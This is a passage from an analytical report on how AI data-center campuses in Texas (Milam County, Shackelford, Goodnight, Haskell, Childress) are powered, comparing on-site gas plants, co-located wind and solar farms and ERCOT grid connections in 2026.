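The engines are a bigger uncertainty than the buildings. Satellite images from April 13, 2026, showed five buildings going up and foundations for two more, but no generating equipment. In mid-2026 Thomas still could not see any. In November Thomas published an image from October 18 and described construction as "well underway", but did not report any installed engines. The first building needs about 50 engines. Crusoe took 13 months to build its ten-turbine plant at Abilene. VoltaGrid would have to build faster than that, or have started by early summer, to have the engines ready when the building is.

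### Milam County: solar, batteries and probably the grid

SB Energy started in 2019 as a renewable-energy company and now also builds data centers. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in it in January 2026, and an OpenAI affiliate leased two buildings in Milam County for 15 years. The companies put the site's capacity at 1.2 GW, which Epoch AI treats as facility power.

The power plans for Milam County are much vaguer than Shackelford's. In their January statement, published by OpenAI, the companies said they would build new generation for the campus and "protect Texas ratepayers". pv magazine USA (2026) described that generation as large-scale solar power with storage. According to Epoch, SB Energy will fund enough generation and storage to supply most of the campus's electricity, leaving the grid to supply the rest. The data-center directory Baxtel, in *OpenAI Stargate: Milam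 County, TX*, lists Oncor as the utility.

Baxtel also says the buildings will draw power from SB Energy's neighboring solar farms, the 900 MW Orion Solar Belt. But SB Energy had already sold power from Orion to Google, so the campus will need new plants to add to the state's supply. Taking power directly from Orion could also require PUC approval under Senate Bill 6, because Orion is an existing plant.

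Supplying "most" of the campus's electricity with solar, meaning more than half, would take at least about 1.7 GW of panels, nearly twice the size of Orion. This assumes that the campus averages 70% of its 1.2 GW, or 840 MW, and that the panels average a quarter of their maximum output. Before sunrise on a winter morning, once the batteries had run down, the campus would need almost all its power from somewhere else. Unless SB Energy adds gas plants, the campus will need a grid connection close to its full 1.2 GW, even if the grid supplies less than half of its energy over the year.

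Construction began in 2025. The first building, code-named "Freebird", covers 548,950 square feet and costs $470 million, and its builders expected to finish by October 15, according to Data Center Map. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* still listed 0 MW of IT power, with framing and roofing in progress. SB Energy's filing for a stock-market listing, quoted in Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026), suggests that Milam was not close to opening in September. The company expected its first data-center revenue from a 50 MW project near Austin instead. In November, Baxtel listed the Milam site as under construction and planned for 2027.

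SoftBank may have larger plans for Milam County. Entities linked to it have bought another 4,709 acres there, on a ranch that includes a closed aluminum smelter, according to The Real Deal's *SoftBank tied to detail-sparse land purchase in Milam County* (2026). They have not said what the land is for.

### Does on-site power save time?

Developers build their own plants mainly for speed. By Thomas's figures, opening all of Shackelford a year earlier would bring in an extra $14–17 billion in revenue. The gain would be smaller after costs, and Oracle could install some of the chips elsewhere while it waited, but it would still be large enough to justify an expensive power plant.

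The power company Vistra and two partners plan 486 MW of on-site supply for a new AI campus near Midland, Texas, by the last quarter of 2027, while a grid connection could follow in 2029 at the earliest, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus*. If both dates hold, building on site will provide power at least a year sooner than waiting for the grid.

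Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (June 2026) argues that the strategy has not worked so far. Amazon began building a grid-powered campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as Crusoe started at Abilene. By Cleanview's satellite analysis, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when it had five times Abilene's capacity. Crusoe had planned to complete its third and fourth buildings that month but missed the date.

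This is good evidence that a grid connection can be fast where one is available, but weaker evidence that gas plants slow a campus down. Crusoe opened its first two buildings at Abilene, which had turbines beside them, faster than any others Cleanview had measured, though the later buildings depended mostly on the grid. Some gas-powered campuses have also been built quickly, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, which uses on-site turbines and which Epoch AI ranked in July 2026 as the largest AI data center in the world. We also can't infer from New Carlisle how long a developer would wait for 2 GW in Texas. Amazon itself chose an off-grid campus there. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it had bought a site in Pecos County with a permit for 7.65 GW of gas turbines, and that it would move to the grid when a connection became available.

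Cleanview's cost comparison has a similar weakness. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips, against a typical $9–11 billion for a building with a grid connection. The power plant can explain only part of that gap. In December 2025 Crusoe ordered 1.21 GW of turbines for $1.25 billion, or about $1 billion per gigawatt. Installation, spare units and pipelines would add to this, but probably not another $7 billion. Some of the gap must come from the buildings or from the cost of working around the clock.

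Shackelford's realistic alternative to generating its own power was a place in Batch Zero. ERCOT has not yet allocated any capacity to the projects competing in it, and many will need new transmission lines afterward. Despite the missed target, engines that start in the spring or summer of 2027 would probably supply power years before a new 2 GW grid connection could. Google has avoided some of the wait by choosing Texas sites beside wind farms, solar farms and transmission lines.

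On-site plants can face delays too. In March 2026 New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to another Stargate campus, Project Jupiter, and a developer in New Jersey has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant meant to serve Microsoft. Shackelford now has its permit, so the main remaining risk is the plant itself, because nobody has run a data center on 620 piston engines before.

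Oracle and OpenAI declined to discuss Shackelford's power supply in October 2025, although VoltaGrid confirmed that its plant would eventually support 1.4 GW of computing. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Denise Dresser, defended the company's overall strategy in a staff memo written before Cleanview's article, saying that it had acted faster than its rivals on computing and had "a real structural advantage". In an August letter to Greg Abbott, OpenAI (2026) promised to pay the full infrastructure costs of the projects it develops and to support new generation in Texas. OpenAI did not say in either document whether gas engines are faster than the grid.

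### How many planned plants get built

Most on-site plants for data centers still exist only on paper. Cleanview's figures for the whole United States show how far they had got by two dates in 2026:

| Status | Mid-2026 | Fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 2.0 GW (2%) | 4.9 GW (4%) |
| Under construction | 1.1 GW (1%) | 15.8 GW (14%) |
| All plans | about 90 GW | over 115 GW |

The mid-2026 column comes from *Bypassing the Grid*, and the later one from Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The table shows a fourteenfold rise in capacity under construction, partly because Cleanview switched between the two counts to a new tracker that follows each generating unit and covers more plants. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, said that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June.

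Developers announced more than nine-tenths of the mid-2026 total after the start of 2025, so few of the plants have had time to open, and the 4% should not be read as a success rate. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* offers a better guide in its forecast for the end of 2027. The forecast was 13 GW in operation by then if every project with a signed tenant met its schedule, and perhaps only 5 GW if many ran late.

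A signed tenant matters because lenders want to know who will pay. Fermi America, which plans a campus of up to 17 GW near Amarillo, says that construction is underway, but Cleanview's satellite images in June 2026 showed that no noticeable work had been done there for months. Without a tenant, the company could not raise the money. Shackelford has a tenant, a permit, a gas supplier and several buildings standing, so it is among the plants on Cleanview's list that are more likely to be finished, though probably not on its original schedule.

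## Goodnight, Haskell and Childress: campuses beside wind, solar and transmission lines

Vantage plans to run its Shackelford campus without the grid, but Google and Crusoe are building at three other Texas sites beside power plants and high-voltage lines that already exist or are being built at the same time. Goodnight and Childress are in the Panhandle, where Texas built ERCOT lines to collect wind power, and Haskell County is about an hour north of Abilene.

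The approach relies on data being easier to move than electricity. In comments to the Public Utility Commission (PUC), Crusoe (2025) argued that running fiber-optic cable to a remote power plant is more efficient than building transmission lines at ratepayers' expense. Google gives a similar reason for its Haskell site, which it expects to require less new infrastructure and make better use of the existing grid.

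### What a wind or solar farm next door can supply

A wind farm needs a grid connection large enough for its maximum output, which it rarely produces. A data center at the same connection point can use the farm's power when the wind blows and draw power from the grid over the same line when it doesn't. ERCOT bills the site for the difference, an arrangement called net metering. If the farm produces 200 MW while the data center uses 260 MW, the site buys 60 MW.

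The wind farm at Goodnight can produce up to 265.5 MW. GridInfo's *Goodnight* lists its annual output as 796.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh), an average of 91 MW, or 34% of the maximum. The PUC has approved 525 MW of data-center load beside it. If that load averages 70% of its maximum, or about 370 MW, the farm could supply at most a quarter of the electricity over a year. Its output could range from almost nothing in calm hours to about 70% of the average load in strong wind.

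The grid connection therefore has to be big enough for the whole 525 MW, about twice what the farm can send out. Crusoe didn't have to find a new connection point but still had to enlarge the existing one. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* cites satellite images that show the substation expanding in December 2025 and nearly finished in April 2026.

Solar power is more predictable but stops every night, and batteries usually hold only a few hours' supply.

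### Goodnight: half a campus on the grid

Crusoe is developing the six-building Goodnight campus for Google near the town of Claude, in Armstrong County. In July 2026 Epoch AI projected that the campus would have 1,006 MW of IT power and about 2.0 million H100-equivalents by October 2027, at a capital cost of $38.1 billion. No building was running at the time. Epoch expected the first, which has the same design as those at Abilene, to start around December 15, 2026, and the second two months later.

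A permit application that Crusoe filed in January 2026 describes two separate power systems, according to Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026). Buildings 1 to 4 would use the grid, with diesel generators as backup. Buildings 5 and 6 would run off-grid, powered only by a 933 MW gas plant. The plant could also support Building 4, "to reduce the load on the utility grid".

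The buildings' likely power needs suggest how the supply divides. The table uses Epoch's IT power figures from July 2026 and assumes that cooling and other overhead add 30%:

| Buildings | IT power | Facility power | Likely supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 206 MW | 268 MW | First grid load the PUC approved (265 MW) |
| 3 | 200 MW | 260 MW | Second grid load the PUC approved (260 MW) |
| 4 | 200 MW | 260 MW | Grid, with support from the gas plant |
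| 5 and 6 | 400 MW | 520 MW | Gas plant only |

With that overhead, demand from the first three buildings almost exactly matches the two approved loads, leaving nothing for Building 4. The gas plant is also much bigger than Buildings 5 and 6 require. It could supply Buildings 4, 5 and 6, which together need about 780 MW, with a few turbines to spare. Building 4 may therefore depend on gas far more than the application implies.

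The plant would have 20 jet-derived turbines based on GE Vernova's LM6000. Crusoe is buying them through ProEnergy and Dynamis instead of from GE Vernova. The turbines could emit up to 4.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Cleanview saw none on the site in a satellite image from February 24, 2026. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) reported in late September that the plant had pipeline capacity under contract from December but still had problems with its permit and water supply.

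Google confirmed that it has an agreement for the wind power but said it had no contract for the gas power, according to Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co location test case*. A person familiar with the talks told Cleanview in the spring that the companies were still negotiating how much gas power Google would use. Trinetti reported that Google has since taken control of the main data-center site through a lease financed by a group led by Bank of America. Unless Google finds about 780 MW more grid capacity, it will have to use the gas plant or leave half the campus without power.

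### Which grid Goodnight uses

The PUC's orders show that Goodnight's approved loads are on ERCOT's grid, although Cleanview places the campus in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs a neighboring part of the eastern grid. According to White & Case's law-firm note *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the commission reviewed the loads under a section of Senate Bill 6 that covers only large loads beside generators registered with ERCOT, and it required the second load to disconnect from ERCOT's system in an emergency. Baxtel's *Crusoe* page for the first building lists Greenbelt Electric Cooperative as the ERCOT utility and Oncor as the owner of the transmission lines.

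### Conditions on sharing a wind farm's connection

The PUC voted 5–0 in April 2026 to approve the first load at Goodnight, according to E&E News' *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*. It approved the second in July, six and a half months after the application. Batch Zero is much slower, since ERCOT will not finish its study before April 2027. But this comparison makes the wind-farm route look faster than it is, because Crusoe had done some of the work before the law took effect. Crusoe complained in 2025 that the new review could add up to 180 days to projects that already had grid agreements and were under construction.

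As a condition of the approvals, the campus must be ready to stop drawing grid power within 30 minutes whenever ERCOT orders it to in an emergency. It can shut down its servers or switch them to backup power. ERCOT pays nothing for this, and the PUC bars the site from programs that pay customers to use less power during shortages.

Crusoe objected to applying the rule to the second load. It had transferred that load to a new company, Ensign Infrastructure, which joined the objection. They argued that the rule was meant to return the wind farm's output to the grid, and that shutting down the first 265 MW load would already do that. The PUC replied that if the second load kept running, it would use the wind power before any of it reached the grid.

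The PUC is right about a windy day, but on a calm day the farm has no power to return to the grid, and the rule only gives ERCOT a free 525 MW cut in demand. ERCOT's broader concern was that, without the rule, a developer could put a huge data center beside a small generator and leave most of the data center's load exempt from emergency cuts.

Crusoe also said its servers need at least an hour to shut down safely, because a faster shutdown could damage hardware and lose computing work. In its order, the PUC asked ERCOT to give an hour's notice "when practicable" but kept the 30-minute limit. The PUC treated the risk as one that developers accept in exchange for a faster connection.

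After the second order, GridTracker co-founder Chris Talley wrote on LinkedIn that this kind of site now essentially needs full backup capacity, according to Construction Dive. He later explained that he meant enough to run without the grid for a meaningful period, though he called this an "untested assumption". Goodnight would come close, because Crusoe's plans include 173 diesel generators totaling 519 MW, almost equal to the two loads, although air permits often limit how long diesel generators may run. Google also has contracts with utilities in other states to cut or shift up to 1 GW of demand at peak times, according to a June 2026 Power Magazine article on its Texas projects.

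Both PUC approvals came before Greg Abbott's August 3 halt, but the halt also covered ERCOT's final permission to start drawing power, which Building 1 probably still needed. The building could therefore miss Epoch's December date even if construction is finished. The state's pause on environmental permits, which ended by mid-November, would also have delayed the gas plant's application.

### Haskell County: the power plant came first

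In November 2025 Google announced data centers in Haskell County as part of a $40 billion investment in Texas. One will stand beside the Quantum Clean Energy Project, a solar and battery plant built by the developer Intersect, which Google bought in March 2026. The plant began operating in June 2026, according to Intersect, shortly after construction of the data center started. Until the data center opens, Quantum's power has to go to the grid.

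Intersect's *Quantum* page gives the solar capacity as both 840 MW and 640 MW. The larger figure is probably the panels' direct-current capacity and the smaller the plant's alternating-current capacity, since developers often install more panels than their inverters can convert at once. If the plant runs at a quarter of its capacity on average, its output over the year averages about 160 to 210 MW.

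The batteries hold 1.3 GWh, enough to supply about 93 MW through a 14-hour winter night. Google's announcement does not include the data center's capacity, but if the campus drew a steady 500 MW, solar would cover a third to two-fifths of its annual electricity use, and full batteries could run it for 2.6 hours. The grid would have to supply the rest, including the full 500 MW for most of a winter night.

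Even 2.6 hours of battery power is useful on summer evenings. ERCOT's supply is often tightest just after sunset, when solar output disappears but air conditioners are still running. If the campus runs on batteries then and draws on the grid later at night, it adds little to demand when supply is tightest. This can reduce the need for new power plants, but the campus would still need lines that can carry its full demand unless it agreed to limit what it draws.

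Building a new plant may also have spared Google the review that Goodnight went through. Senate Bill 6 requires that review for operating generators that were registered with ERCOT by September 1, 2025, and Quantum started up nine months later. Google would still need a grid connection for the data center, and it did not say in its announcement which approvals it had. If the application was still in ERCOT's process in August, the halt covered it. A delay of a few months would matter less at Haskell than at Goodnight, because the building there was at an early stage.

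### Childress: two campuses and one town

Crusoe (2026) announced on July 15 that it would build a 1.0 GW campus at Childress with Lancium, its partner at Abilene. Lancium will again provide the land and the grid connection. The companies plan to install solar panels and batteries on the site but have not disclosed the capacity of either. The campus will probably depend mainly on ERCOT's grid.

Some trade press gave the campus's capacity as 1.4 GW, rather than Crusoe's 1.0 GW. The lower figure may be IT power and the higher one facility power. Crusoe's three planned buildings would have 1.0 GW of IT power and need about 1.35 GW of facility power if each matched those it is building for Microsoft at Abilene. But Crusoe describes the 1.0 GW as "grid-connected capacity", so it is the safer figure for what the site can draw.

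Baxtel's *Crusoe* page for Childress says ERCOT has approved a 1 GW connection, and lists AEP Texas as the utility and February 2028 as the completion date for the first building. Bloomberg reported in June that Meta would be the customer. Crusoe's announcement does not mention ERCOT's approval, and Baxtel does not say whether it is final or covers only the engineering studies. Completed studies could qualify the campus as "Base load", the category that keeps its existing capacity in Batch Zero, but the audit would still apply.

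The halt does not seem to have stopped construction. Crews started work in July, and Crusoe registered all three buildings with the state in September, while approvals were frozen. Crusoe can wait for ERCOT because the first building won't need power for more than a year, but it risks spending heavily on buildings before the state decides how to treat them.

About a mile and a half away, IREN runs a campus that it built for Bitcoin mining and is now converting to AI. Like Crusoe at Abilene, it started with a working grid connection. IREN is building four data centers there for Microsoft, each with 50 MW of IT power. According to The Energy Mag, it had delivered the first and was testing the second by August 2026, and the other two were due by the end of the year. In November, EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* reported that completion could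 slip by weeks or months.

The halt was aimed at data centers still "advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process", so it should not have affected power that IREN was already using at Childress. IREN could need new approval to draw more than its existing connection there allows. In September, IREN announced conditional Base load status in Batch Zero for a different site, a planned 2 GW campus at Sweetwater.

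### Does speed require on-site gas?

Cleanview has cited Amazon's grid-powered campus in Indiana to argue that relying on gas plants has not made OpenAI faster. Google's Texas sites also seem to support that argument, and the first stage of Goodnight is good evidence for it. Crews began clearing land there in May 2025. If Building 1 starts in mid-December 2026, it will have taken 19 months without any gas turbines, three months longer than the first building at Abilene took.

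The power supply does not appear to have caused the extra months. By late April 2026, the PUC had approved the first load and the substation was almost ready, but crews were only starting to install Building 1's cooling equipment. A gas plant would not have helped Crusoe finish the building sooner, though it might have let Google start without waiting for ERCOT's final permission during the halt.

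The rest of Goodnight is much weaker evidence. The approved grid loads cover only about 40% of the roughly 1.3 GW the whole campus needs, and Crusoe plans to supply most of the rest with gas. Building the gas plant may not be fast either. Epoch expects all six buildings to be running by October 2027, but Crusoe took 13 months to build a plant at Abilene with less than half the capacity of the one planned for Goodnight. Even if Crusoe started the Goodnight plant in December 2026 and built it in the same 13 months, it would finish in January 2028.

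The Haskell data center is still at too early a stage to settle the question, though Quantum shows that Google can have a large solar and battery plant running well before the computers need it. Google announced its next site of this kind, the Meitner Energy Center in the Panhandle, in June 2026. Meitner will have more than 1 GW of wind, solar and batteries, but Google says that gas plants on the site will supply a minority of its power to keep it reliable.
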